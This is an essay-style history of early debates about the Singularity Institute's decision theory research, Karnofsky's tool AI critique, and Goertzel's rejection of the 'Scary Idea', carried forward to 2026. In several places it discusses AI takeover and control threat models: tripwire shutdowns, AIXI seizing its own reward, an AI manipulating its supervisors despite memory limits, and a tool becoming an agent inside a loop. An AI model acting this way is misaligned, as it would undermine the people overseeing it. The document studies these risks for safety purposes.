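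People around the institute were already trying to write a list. A participant in its Visiting Fellows programme, who was not speaking for the institute, said that a group had collected hundreds of problems and was starting to turn them into a roadmap. When a reader complained that the group was keeping the problems from people who could help, the participant replied that nobody yet knew which ones needed solving, or whether the group had phrased them correctly. A former fellow remembered pushing for work like this and mostly being told that everyone should leave thinking about Friendliness to Yudkowsky.

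Muehlhauser's later *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* set out a plan for a public list. Yudkowsky would spend a month describing the problems for Less Wrong, and a larger team would then restate them for academics as formally as possible. In the October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky still described the strategy as finding people who could "plot all the theoretical problems between here and there". His own next job was to describe a batch of open problems as quickly as he could, perhaps on Facebook. So for most of this period, nobody could check how much closer a result in decision theory had brought Friendly AI.

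### Wei Dai's case for waiting

multifoliaterose thought the work might be useless. Wei Dai thought it might do harm. Dai had invented updateless decision theory (UDT), but in Less Wrong discussions around 2011 and 2012 he wrote that he had mostly stopped working on the subject because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI.

He thought the chance of success would be tiny even with a complete solution to decision theory. Researchers would still have to solve ethics, consciousness and other philosophical problems, some of them thousands of years old, probably within a few decades. Then they would have to build the answers into an AGI, check the design and avoid dangerous bugs before any less careful project finished.

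Decision theory might help the less careful projects. Dai believed that AIXI would fail partly because its decision theory was wrong, and that the people trying to make AIXI practical had not noticed. A published solution could show them what to fix. The few people on the decision theory mailing list also made up a large share of everyone working on decision theory for AI, so their choices could matter more than expected for such a small group.

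Dai therefore wanted to wait for either whole brain emulation, which would scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as a program, or intelligence amplification, which would make living people smarter. Either might give researchers a much better chance at the philosophy. Emulated researchers running at high speed could spend thousands of subjective years on it, compared with the 50 to 80 years that one participant thought most likely without them. In the meantime, Dai considered ethics and the study of philosophical method the only safe topics within Friendly AI.

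Dai gave an example in which the work multiplies the chance of Friendly AI by 10 and the chance of unfriendly AI by only 1.1. The work could still do more harm than good if Friendly AI was very unlikely to begin with.

The following calculation uses his two multipliers, but the other numbers are invented for illustration. Unfriendly AI has a 50% chance of arriving first, and its arrival is always a disaster. Friendly AI always turns out well. If emulation arrives before either, things turn out well 40% of the time.

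| | Friendly AI first | Unfriendly AI first | Emulation first | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI starts at 0.1%, no decision theory work | 0.1% | 50% | 49.9% | 20.1% |
| The same, with the work | 1% | 55% | 44% | 18.6% |
| Friendly AI starts at 1%, no decision theory work | 1% | 50% | 49% | 20.6% |
| The same, with the work | 10% | 55% | 35% | 24.0% |

In this example, the work does more harm than good unless Friendly AI starts with more than about a 0.4% chance. At a workshop the institute held after its 2011 Singularity Summit, participants' estimates gave roughly a 14% chance of a good outcome if AI came before emulation. Combined with the 50% figure for unfriendly AI, this implies that Friendly AI starts at about 8%, and the work would then be worthwhile if it raised that chance to about 11.5%. Dai was far more pessimistic than the workshop and wondered whether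 its estimate included partial successes.

His main opponent in the discussion was just as pessimistic about Friendly AI but doubted that emulation would help much, so they disagreed as much about emulation as about decision theory. The opponent argued that emulation would speed up every AGI project, not just the safe ones. Safety researchers would benefit only if they controlled most of the emulations, which seemed no more likely than solving Friendly AI beforehand. If emulation leads to a good outcome only 5% of the time instead of 40%, the decision theory work is worthwhile even if Friendly AI starts with a 0.1% chance of success, adding about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome.

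Dai replied that a race to control emulation would be fairer than a direct race to AGI. Friendly AI is harder to build than AGI, so its researchers would need a large lead to win the direct race, but a small lead in emulation might be enough. The winner would also have no strong reason to rush into building an AGI. Dai's opponent thought the winner might rush anyway, out of "natural stupidity", and saw this as a reason to develop enough theory beforehand to make delay respectable.

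Even supporters of emulation did not expect it to make the world safe by itself. Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, argued that it might help people build safe AI but was not a stable end state. *Will the Emulations Save Us from the Robots*, a Less Wrong discussion, included the worry that emulations could edit themselves until they were no longer much like people. Those that gave up human values might be the ones that prospered. Others pointed out that the brain research needed for emulation could produce a brain-inspired AI first.

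### Would stopping mean losing?

The same opponent argued that decision theory could not be separated from the theory of Friendly AI. Thinking about decisions had helped clarify what beliefs and observations mean, what influences a choice and where in an agent to look for its preferences, all of which a Friendly AI project needs to understand. If everyone who cared about safety stopped developing the theory, they would "lose automatically", because other people would keep building AGI.

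Dai answered that he wanted a pause until emulation or intelligence amplification was close, and would drop the idea if ordinary AI proved much easier than either. The opponent replied that avoiding catastrophe for a while still leaves the risk of one later, whereas a working Friendly AI would provide permanent safety. If disaster is nearly certain in the long run, work that brings it slightly closer does little harm, and even a small chance of preventing it may justify that harm.

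This reply assumes that disaster is nearly certain without the work. If waiting has a good chance of leading to a safer route, as Dai believed, bringing disaster closer reduces that chance. The opponent also suggested doing the research but keeping the results private. Dai thought that secrets are hard to keep, and pointed out that secrecy would remove much of the benefit.

Dai also complained that the institute was inconsistent. Its workshop report advised against speeding up emulation, mainly because this might bring superintelligent machines sooner. He asked whether the same reasoning applied to ordinary AI and was told that it did. Yet the institute was promoting decision theory, which he thought might speed up AI, and he could not see why it had not demanded an equally careful analysis first.

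### How much of AGI is decision theory?

Dai's worry would matter much less if decision theory made little difference to building AGI. A participant familiar with the institute's strategy discussions told him that most people there considered it a very small piece of the work. Decision theory also drew talented people towards AI safety, while better brain scanning would help every emulation project, careful or not. The participant granted that Dai's conclusion would follow if Friendly AI research had almost no chance of success and decision theory were central to AGI.

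Dai agreed that decision theory was probably a small piece, but he had raised the question on the mailing list and had not heard a strong argument that it must be a small one. For all he knew, the right decision theory and a few other key technologies would be enough to build an AGI.

Another commenter argued that the basics were already known: an agent should choose whatever has the highest expected utility, and the hard part is doing this efficiently. In the taskification thread, a reader had similarly claimed that existing decision theory was good enough to automate 99% of jobs, but that nobody knew how to implement it. Dai offered AIXI as a counterexample, since it would go badly wrong even with unlimited computing power. The commenter partly conceded this, agreeing that AIXI does not understand that it is part of the world and so might damage its own hardware without realising what this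 would do to it. But the commenter thought developers could get a long way before such problems mattered, and that smarter machines could help solve them later. The commenter added that if the problems stayed unsolved, the machines wouldn't work and nobody would buy them.

Market pressure can correct only the faults that customers notice. An AI might do its job well for years and still have a flaw that matters only when it redesigns itself or gains much more power. The commenter accepted that security might be a reason to start on these problems early. Another participant noted that an AI with a faulty decision theory could still work, but that people should demand more of one they trusted with great power. If so, better decision theory would help safe AI more than unsafe AI, which might not need it.

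Newcomers found this confusing. In the *Stupid Questions Open Thread* of December 2011, one asked where decision theory fitted into "The Plan". This person understood that decision theory was supposed to keep an AI's values stable when the AI modified itself, but most of what they read seemed to be about dealing with other agents. They asked why not let the AI work that out, since it would be smarter than its designers.

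They got several different answers:

- An AI that can rewrite itself may be a very different agent tomorrow, so planning for its own future is like bargaining with someone else.
- Other agents are among the most complicated things an AI has to reason about. Puzzles about them are a good way to find gaps in people's understanding of what it means to pursue a goal.
- It is hard to build a transparent and reliable agent without a decision theory, and the standard ones have known faults. An AI might fix these itself, but how it improves itself is also a decision.

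Someone also pointed the newcomer to an older exchange between Dai and Yudkowsky. Dai had written that an AI ought to be able to come up with ideas like UDT by itself, and that finding out how people solve such problems might matter more than the solutions. Otherwise the AI could be stuck with its designers' mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that the general method was much harder to find, since Dai had discovered a decision theory long before he knew how to describe the process of discovering one. Yudkowsky also expected that anyone who understood even part of the general method would find the particular problems easy and solve them first.

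This is a good reason to expect researchers to solve particular problems before the general one. But it doesn't show that they must solve decision theory before building an AI, because a system might learn to reason well without its designers understanding how.

Another newcomer in the thread asked whether anyone had proved that Friendliness could be proved. The answer was that "proving Friendliness" was not yet a clearly defined problem, and that people first had to understand what goals are and what humane goals would be. multifoliaterose had made much the same complaint a year earlier.

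### Trained networks and Dai's later view

Developers built the leading AI systems of 2026 by training neural networks, and did not need UDT or a corrected version of AIXI to do it. Dai's fear that work on decision theory would hasten unsafe AI therefore looks mistaken so far, and the people who called decision theory a small piece of AGI were right about the systems that companies built. The work may also have drawn people into AI safety or into AI generally. Dai was least sure about these social effects, which are hard to measure.

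The same history undermines some of the case for the theory. One commenter in the 2011 thread called it a terrible idea to build AGI like a human brain, because a programmer can't look at a huge trained network and point to what went wrong. But developers went on to build huge trained networks. They can't simply replace a network's decision theory with a better one, so even a complete theory would not tell them how to make a network follow it. The theory has neither noticeably sped up unsafe AI nor made Friendly AI much more likely, so both multipliers in Dai's example now look close to 1.

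Emulation did not arrive first either. Dai had said he would give up waiting if ordinary AI proved much easier than emulation or intelligence amplification, and it has. By his reasoning, people should now work directly on making AI safe. But other kinds of safety research may apply better to trained networks, so his reasoning does not necessarily support work on decision theory.

In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai said he was not sure that UDT was even on the right track. He thought MIRI might have made a mistake in presenting functional decision theory, its variant of UDT, as a clear advance. Academic philosophers might have been more interested to hear that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realised, with many major open problems instead of only the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

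In one of his puzzles, a few CDT agents are hidden in a large group of TDT or UDT agents. Each agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a random partner, and nobody knows who is who. Suppose 90% of the agents use TDT, and the payoffs are the same as before: 50 each if both cooperate, 30 each if both defect, and 70 for a lone defector against 10 for the other player. If the TDT agents all cooperate, they average 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46, which is more than the 30 they would get if they all defected. But the CDT agents, by defecting, average 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66. Yudkowsky had recommended TDT partly because its users end up richer, but in this puzzle they end up poorer than the CDT agents.

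Unlike a UDT agent, humans can't read their own source code, so it isn't clear how they should work out the relation between their decisions and those of others. UDT also leaves no room for caring about oneself in particular, rather than about how the world goes as a whole. People do seem to care about themselves in this way, which makes UDT an awkward basis for an AI meant to serve them.

As far as Dai knew, nobody had definitively solved any of these problems. He had mostly left decision theory for metaphilosophy, which asks how people make progress on philosophical questions. Decision theory was the first of the three steps proposed in 2010, and researchers have still not completed it.

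## Why did GiveWell expect the theory to be irrelevant?

Wei Dai feared that the Singularity Institute's work on decision theory might do harm, but Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute's theory would most likely have no effect. Several of GiveWell's followers had asked for its opinion of the institute.

Karnofsky gave a first answer in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off any discussion of them. But he did not consider the institute a strong choice for donors, and he doubted that it could do much about the dangers.

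In the comments, he complained that the arguments for such charities seemed equally good regardless of the facts about the world, the project or its staff. He preferred projects that expected some results soon, because those results could test the beliefs behind the projects. He also compared giving to the institute with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over your wallet.

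Nick Beckstead, who later worked with Karnofsky, replied that a low chance of success doesn't make an action foolish. In some US states, one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and voting can still be sensible. Karnofsky agreed, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he had no estimate he trusted of the institute's chance of success.

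### The 2011 call with Jaan Tallinn

On 10 May 2011, Karnofsky spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Dario Amodei, later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript and six weeks of emails that followed.

Tallinn wanted the institute to build safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky said this was "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn answered that he put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and that someone with a terminal disease looks for a cure even if it's a bad time to be looking.

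Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought this assumed far too much understanding of the situation. There might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what people expected, or the steps meant to defuse it might set it off. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened.

Decision theory came up when Karnofsky asked about an AI that only answers questions. He said that if a computer can calculate the results of different actions, people can have it report those results instead of acting on them. Tallinn replied that the calculation itself must have no harmful side effects, such as turning the planet into computer hardware to find the answer. He said this would be very hard to ensure if the system could rewrite its own code, "hence the need for reflectively consistent decision theory".

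Karnofsky called this "just one more assumption". In his view, the institute's work would matter only if a superintelligent machine appeared almost overnight and did so by rewriting its own code. Tallinn granted that AI could arrive suddenly in ways the institute's current work did not address. For example, emulated scientists might quickly build an AGI.

Karnofsky's reply questioned the first step of the institute's argument from self-modification, that a capable AI may rewrite itself. If an AI won't rewrite itself, designers have much less reason to look for a decision rule that recommends its own use.

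In the emails, Karnofsky said he doubted the step because a program that improves itself needs some way to tell whether a change has made it more intelligent. A chess program can play simulated games and count its wins, but a program meant to reach general intelligence would seem to need a simulation of the whole world. Otherwise its programmers would have to understand general intelligence well enough to write a test for it, and by then they could build the AGI themselves. Tallinn thought it would be easier to use early versions of an AI to help build later ones.

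Developers eventually found a route that neither man had described, training neural networks to predict enormous amounts of human writing. This required neither a simulated world nor a formal theory of intelligence. As Tallinn expected, developers now use their AI systems to help build the next ones.

### A Google Maps for everything

Karnofsky called his alternative the "Google Maps AGI". Google Maps compares routes, displays the best one and lets the user change the destination or ask for another road. It doesn't drive the car. He imagined a program that did the same for any goal, and sketched it in pseudocode. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

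```
goal = understand(what the user asked for)
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = how well the outcome meets the goal
    keep the action if its score is the highest so far
report(best action)
```

The data and the list of actions are fixed. The last line displays the best action, with its likely consequences at different times, and the program then stops. Karnofsky thought only the prediction step had to exceed what people and computers could already do. He expected programmers to write it by working out how humans make predictions and running the same method on better hardware.

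Tallinn said the prediction step was what worried him. He asked what would stop a powerful predictor from seeking more computing power to answer a very hard question, such as an unsolved problem in mathematics. Karnofsky replied that prediction is only calculation. People forecast the results of an action without performing it, and he saw no reason why a computer couldn't do the same.

Tallinn's other objection was that anyone could easily turn a tool into an agent by writing a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best action and carried it out. The query might be, for instance, which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but he wasn't certain that the result would be very powerful.

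He thought a Google Maps AGI could still be dangerous, because a greedy owner could use it to develop superweapons and take over the world. But he thought such an owner would have no interest in Friendliness research, and that a well-meaning owner who accepted checks from other people would be safe without it.

Near the end of the exchange, Tallinn listed four things Karnofsky would have to show to prove the institute's work worthless. The first AGI would have to be of the Google Maps kind, its predictions would have to have no side effects, nobody could use it to build another kind of AGI, and none of the institute's work could apply to it. Tallinn put the chance of the first three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%.

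Karnofsky answered that this wasn't his main reason for doubt. He thought it more likely that people working with narrower AI would overtake the institute's research before anyone built an AGI. He argued that an AI superhuman only at philosophy could quickly work out everything the institute had, and much more. In his view, anyone developing knowledge that would be useless until society could build an AGI was "almost guaranteeing" that a better tool for producing that knowledge would come first.

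Tallinn, who gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, objected that Karnofsky couldn't assume such a tool would appear in time. Karnofsky found that estimate reasonable. He used "far" in the future to mean that many revolutionary technologies would come first, even if they all came within 20 years.

### The essay of May 2012

Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. His colleagues agreed with the conclusion, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments.

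He criticized "Friendliness theory", meaning any theory that would help make the first powerful AGI Friendly. He said little about decision theory by name and did not assess any particular result. His objections apply to decision theory because the institute was developing it as part of Friendliness theory, for agents that would act in the world and rewrite themselves.

An outsider would have found the results hard to judge anyway. In a comment under the essay, Muehlhauser called timeless decision theory (TDT) the institute's "major public technical breakthrough", but acknowledged that the institute had not written it up in a form most researchers could follow. It had hired a philosopher, Rachael Briggs, to do so.

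Karnofsky's first objection was that even a successful theory would not make an AGI safe. Even if the institute built an AGI it believed to be Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the argument, he put the chance of an outcome as bad as unfriendly AI at more than 90%. The designers might have chosen disastrous values, or written good ones down wrongly. The AGI's model of the world might contain a flaw that showed up only after it had made large changes. He quoted Dai's comparison with security proofs in cryptography, which often turn out to be wrong, and added that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

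His second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought almost all existing software could run as a tool. Programmers can leave out the action if they can separate it from the calculation. A tool AGI might help people think about Friendliness so well that it made all earlier theory "moot". People could also use it to test a set of goals before giving them to an agent.

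He considered three answers that people had given him:

- **An AGI will improve itself, and this will make it an agent.** Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool.
- **A tool will have to gather data, which is already a kind of action.** It could instead explain what data it wanted and why. People could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once experience showed that the review was unnecessary.
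- **People will build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals.** Anyone that reckless would not slow down to use Friendliness theory, so the world would need security measures to stop them.

The last reply leaves out a large group of people. A company might build agents because customers want them and still adopt safety methods that didn't cost too much. Theory could help such a company if it applied to the kind of system the company was building.

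Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's work mattered only if events took a very specific path. Specialised AI might transform people's ability to prepare for AGI, or change the world so much that old theories no longer applied. "Intelligent" and "Friendly" might also be hard to separate in practice. As far as he knew, programmers could judge the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri only by how helpful it was. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

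One of his 90% figures is the chance of disaster if somebody builds a supposedly Friendly AGI and switches it on. The other is the chance that the distinction turns out not to matter.

Karnofsky didn't calculate the second figure, but an invented example shows how doubts about a specific path can multiply. Suppose the theory matters only if all five of these things happen:

1. AGI arrives before better tools overtake the theory.
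2. It is an agent.
3. It improves by rewriting its own code.
4. Its builders choose to use the theory.
5. The theory turns out to be right, although nobody could test it.

If each of the five items has a 60% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Yudkowsky replied, roughly, that some of the items don't belong on the list. If the theory would also help people build safe tools that never rewrite themselves, the second and third items aren't needed, and the chance rises to 0.6³, or about 22%.

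### Replies from Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser

After reading a draft of the essay, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that its complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group.

Yudkowsky answered that complaint on 12 June 2012. He argued that building a safe tool would take mostly the same skills as building a safe agent. Both would need, for example, a model of the world and a way to find the user within it. In his view, a Friendly AI specialist was someone who could read the mathematics of a design and see what it would do in reality. Such a specialist might see from AIXI's equations that it would seize control of its own reward, or see from a decision theory that an agent using it would give in to blackmail.

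He conceded part of Karnofsky's case. If people could build a superhuman tool that didn't improve itself, which he thought unlikely, they would not have to solve the problems of self-modification. The institute would then put less emphasis on recruiting people with experience in the mathematics of reflection, and would stop specialising in it. He thought this would remove "only one dimension of the work", but that dimension became central to the institute's research the following year.

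Yudkowsky also argued that the pseudocode left out most of the difficulty. No program can check every possible action, so even Google Maps has to use shortcuts, and the answer a program finds depends on which shortcuts it uses. By his account, computer scientists took 30 years to write a program that could solve any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A human brain can't do this unaided, however fast it runs. To outdo humanity at such problems, a tool would have to do original research and write new programs, not just run a human method of prediction on better hardware.

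The final step, reporting the answer, was also hard. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. Telling the tool to prefer plans that people could understand could introduce new faults. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient is certain to die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

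This example doesn't quite fit Karnofsky's pseudocode, which scores the actions a user might take, not the explanations the tool might give. The fault appears once the tool also chooses its explanations by their effects. But designers would be tempted to allow this because they would want people to understand the explanations.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky went on to argue in the comments about whether people could understand a powerful AI's predictions at all. Karnofsky suggested a tool version of AIXI. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI combines a vast number of programs, and nobody could tell what any part of them represented. Karnofsky said he could understand Google Maps through its display, although it didn't process information as he did. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a brain. The program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting Netflix film ratings combined 107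 algorithms, and its predictions would already be much harder to explain.

Yudkowsky questioned whether tools were the natural form for AI. He pointed to software that acts without human approval by adjusting the fuel mix in cars, moving factory robots and placing trades within microseconds. He said people notice programs that make suggestions because they deal with those directly. He added that many researchers had proposed obvious solutions to AI safety, but hardly ever tool AI, so it was unfair to blame the institute for not discussing it.

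In a longer reply on 10 July, Muehlhauser agreed that many of the institute's arguments were vague, that it lacked impressive endorsements and that it had been badly run. He also agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, and added a worry that Karnofsky had not raised. The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but no such proof exists for a "decision theoretic agent" that reliably goes on pursuing the same preferences. The institute's theory was about how to build such an agent.

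Muehlhauser replied to the charge that later tools would overtake the theory. He said the institute wanted a team of experts who could judge, among other things, which research was likely to stay relevant, and did not mean to develop one approach blindly. He argued that waiting was risky because the mathematics might take a long time and AI might arrive soon. AI might also arrive suddenly if fast computers were already plentiful when somebody found the right software. Even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build a dangerous agent.

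This is a good argument for having people who study AI risk, but a much weaker one for working on the theory itself. If the value lies in the experts' judgement, they still need a reason to work on decision theory instead of, say, ways of making an AI's predictions readable.

### Decision theory inside the forecast

One commenter on Karnofsky's essay argued that building a tool would not get rid of the decision theory, because it would reappear in the prediction step. The program has to predict what happens given some action, which can mean at least three things: what would happen if people took the action, what would happen if this computation recommended it, or what can be inferred about the world from the fact that people end up taking it.

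An invented example shows the difference. A thousand drivers follow the same navigation program. The main road takes 30 minutes no matter how many drivers use it. The side road takes 15 minutes when it is almost empty and 45 minutes when all of them use it.

| What the program forecasts | Forecast for the side road | Its advice | What drivers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver takes the side road | 15 minutes | Side road | 45 minutes |
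| Every copy of the program recommends the side road | 45 minutes | Main road | 30 minutes |

The first program treats its advice to one driver as a separate event, much as a causal decision theory (CDT) agent treats its move in a game against its copy. The second treats its advice as the output of a computation that runs in many places, as a TDT agent would. A program that could choose at random would do better still. If it sent a quarter of drivers down the side road, and the delay there rose steadily with traffic, the average journey would take about 28 minutes.

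A program that relied on correlations might make another mistake. If drivers had mostly taken the side road on days when an accident blocked the main one, the program's records would link the side road with bad journeys. It might then warn people away from the side road for no good reason.

So Karnofsky's tool would need some answer to the questions that decision theorists study, even though it never acts. But the example also supports his preference for feedback. Engineers would soon see the traffic jams and could correct the program without settling which decision theory is right. They would have more trouble correcting advice that people follow only once, such as how to respond to a new kind of weapon.

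### Waiting for a better laboratory

Karnofsky returned to the argument in the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published. Yudkowsky had been criticising people who hoped to avoid the basic problems by keeping humans in charge of an AI. He said the AI would manipulate the humans.

Karnofsky agreed that somebody would have to solve the philosophical problems, but thought that progress in AI would provide much better tools for solving them. To him, the "correct laboratory" was one where "you're able to poke your AI", not "our current laboratory of pure theory".

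Yudkowsky asked for a concrete plan for human supervision so that he could point out how the plan would kill everyone. Amodei suggested limiting how much an AI could remember from one step to the next, to give it fewer chances to manipulate people. Yudkowsky answered that whatever made the AI manipulate people the first time would make it do so again after its memory was wiped. He argued that manipulation is useful for almost any goal and hard to define well enough to forbid.

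He didn't rule out an AI that answered questions without having goals. But he thought it would take about 50 years longer to develop than Friendly AI, because programmers would have to understand every part of it themselves. He expected AI systems to help design their successors, and didn't see how a system could do this without goals. Amodei and Steinhardt pointed out that compilers and proof assistants, which have no goals of their own, already help programmers.

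Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved easier than he expected, it would be because an AI's inner workings were easier to understand. Amodei thought this was the centre of the disagreement. Karnofsky's laboratory would be of limited use if researchers could experiment on an AI but couldn't understand how it reacted. Even then, they could learn things about its behaviour that nobody could have worked out in 2013.

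### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

By 2016 Karnofsky advocated work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled that he had once thought experts must have strong reasons for being unconcerned about AI's goals. The difference between tools and agents had seemed likely to be one of them.

Karnofsky gave the details in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he heard more about what AI researchers thought of the subject. Many were uninterested in it, or afraid of seeming unserious, but did not necessarily have an argument against it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message was similar to the institute's. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or condemn the book, but it attracted much praise, and he found the criticisms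 unconvincing. He didn't see any AI researcher use his argument about tools.

He had also learned more about machine learning. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding it for what it does, and he now thought this might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Modern neural networks also seemed extremely hard to interpret. In 2012 he had known that either problem was possible but had felt both were unlikely. He still thought tools had some potential, but he now saw a greater risk that the approach would prove unworkable.

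Karnofsky changed his mind because of new evidence. He did not think he had been careless before, since he had understood the institute's arguments and discussed them at length. He now believed that the problem of giving AI the right goals was real, and that MIRI's staff were among the people who had thought about it most. Neither belief implies that decision theory would help to solve it, and Open Philanthropy still had strong reservations about MIRI's research when it reviewed that work the same year.

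### Tools with a loop around them

The chatbots that became popular in 2022 and 2023 looked much like Karnofsky's tools, in that they produced text and people decided what to do with it. They also contradicted Yudkowsky's estimate that a useful question-answering machine would take decades longer than Friendly AI. Researchers disagree, however, about whether such systems have goals.

Developers then turned language models into agents, much as Tallinn had described. A typical agent is a language model inside a simple loop. A program sends the model a task, carries out the action it proposes, returns the result and prompts it for the next action. By 2026 people commonly used such agents to write software and operate computers. In his published 2011 emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky had expected people to connect tools to the outside world only once they were very confident that this was safe.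 Developers connected them much sooner, because an assistant that finishes a job is more valuable than one that only explains how to do it.

Some of his essay has held up better. Karnofsky imagined people giving a tool more freedom step by step, as they found they no longer needed to review certain requests. Many coding agents work this way. They ask for permission before running a command, and the user can let them stop asking. But his tool was supposed to show people its reasoning clearly, and a language model's explanations don't reliably do that.

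His prediction that the idea of Friendliness would come to seem irrelevant looks wrong so far. Researchers and companies still worry about whether an AI's goals match what people want, a problem they now call "alignment". He was closer to right about the theory, since developers did without it. Much of the research on the safety of AI agents now consists of experiments on real systems, as he wanted.

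AI systems can also now prove new theorems, so they might quickly answer any precisely stated question in decision theory. Yudkowsky anticipated this in his 2012 reply, doubting that anyone could build an AI philosopher and know its answers were right without already having them. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people would still have to judge whether those assumptions describe a good decision.

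## What did people trying to build AGI object to?

Holden Karnofsky wanted safety research to wait for AI systems that people could experiment on. Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang were trying to build such systems. Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and Wang, a researcher at Temple University, was developing an AGI system called NARS. They argued that nobody could learn to make an AGI safe without building early versions of one.

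Both objected to an assumption behind the institute's work on Newcomb's problem and Löb's theorem, namely that designers could use mathematics to work out in advance what would keep an AGI's goals from changing. Neither said much about the problem or the theorem itself.

In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, jointly funded the start of OpenCog. Goertzel took the title of director of research at the institute, although OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The institute later dropped OpenCog after a change of leadership, and he gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011), an interview published in June, still introduced him as an adviser, although he had by then publicly rejected the institute's most alarming belief.

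### The Scary Idea

Goertzel explained his disagreement in a blog post on 29 October 2010, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. After he wrote about OpenCog earlier that month, readers influenced by the institute had told him they hoped the project would fail, because they thought its success would kill everyone. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to their belief that developing advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design is highly likely to end the human race.

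Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this. So he put one together from four claims he had often heard from people around the institute.

| Claim | Goertzel's opinion |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. | Reasonably plausible, though he wasn't convinced. Great intelligence might bring empathy with it. |
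| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them. | Doubtful. Human values have always changed and already take many forms, so they are probably robust. |
| Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it will probably improve itself extremely fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it. | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human. Progress up to that point would be fairly gradual. |
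| A hard takeoff will probably end in disaster unless the AGI started with a provably Friendly design. | Unknown. The odds depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems. |

Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. He objected that the institute's supporters had shown only that a disaster was possible, but spoke as if it were likely. He was more worried that malicious people would use early AGIs to cause massive destruction.

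A Less Wrong reader thought Goertzel had misunderstood the second claim. The reader was mainly worried that programmers would never be able to write down roughly human values, and less worried that such values would drift. Goertzel accepted that writing them down was hard, and wrote in the same essay that human values are vague, always shifting and mostly learned without words. He concluded that an AGI would have to pick them up by living among people.

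Goertzel said more about the first claim in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), where the two debated the essay. He recalled a guest lecture that Anna Salamon, of the institute, gave to a class at Rutgers University in 2010. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity, because a random mind would almost never be friendly. Goertzel objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like way of thinking, and then raise it with care. As he remembered it, Salamon then retreated to saying that the risk was above zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

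Goertzel's objection is a good one, because the claim about random minds shows that friendliness won't appear by luck, but not that careful builders will fail. Another reader of the 2010 essay gave a better argument for expecting them to fail. Programs nearly always have bugs in their untested parts, so a new AGI would probably have bugs in the part that is supposed to stop it from killing people. This argument applies to the AGIs that people actually try to build, but it supports testing as much as proof, and Goertzel favoured testing.

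He asked the institute to drop the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser came close to admitting that it was an intuition. He said publicly that the idea was common at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to try formalising the arguments, then write up those for whatever he still believed.

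### What would a proof of safety prove?

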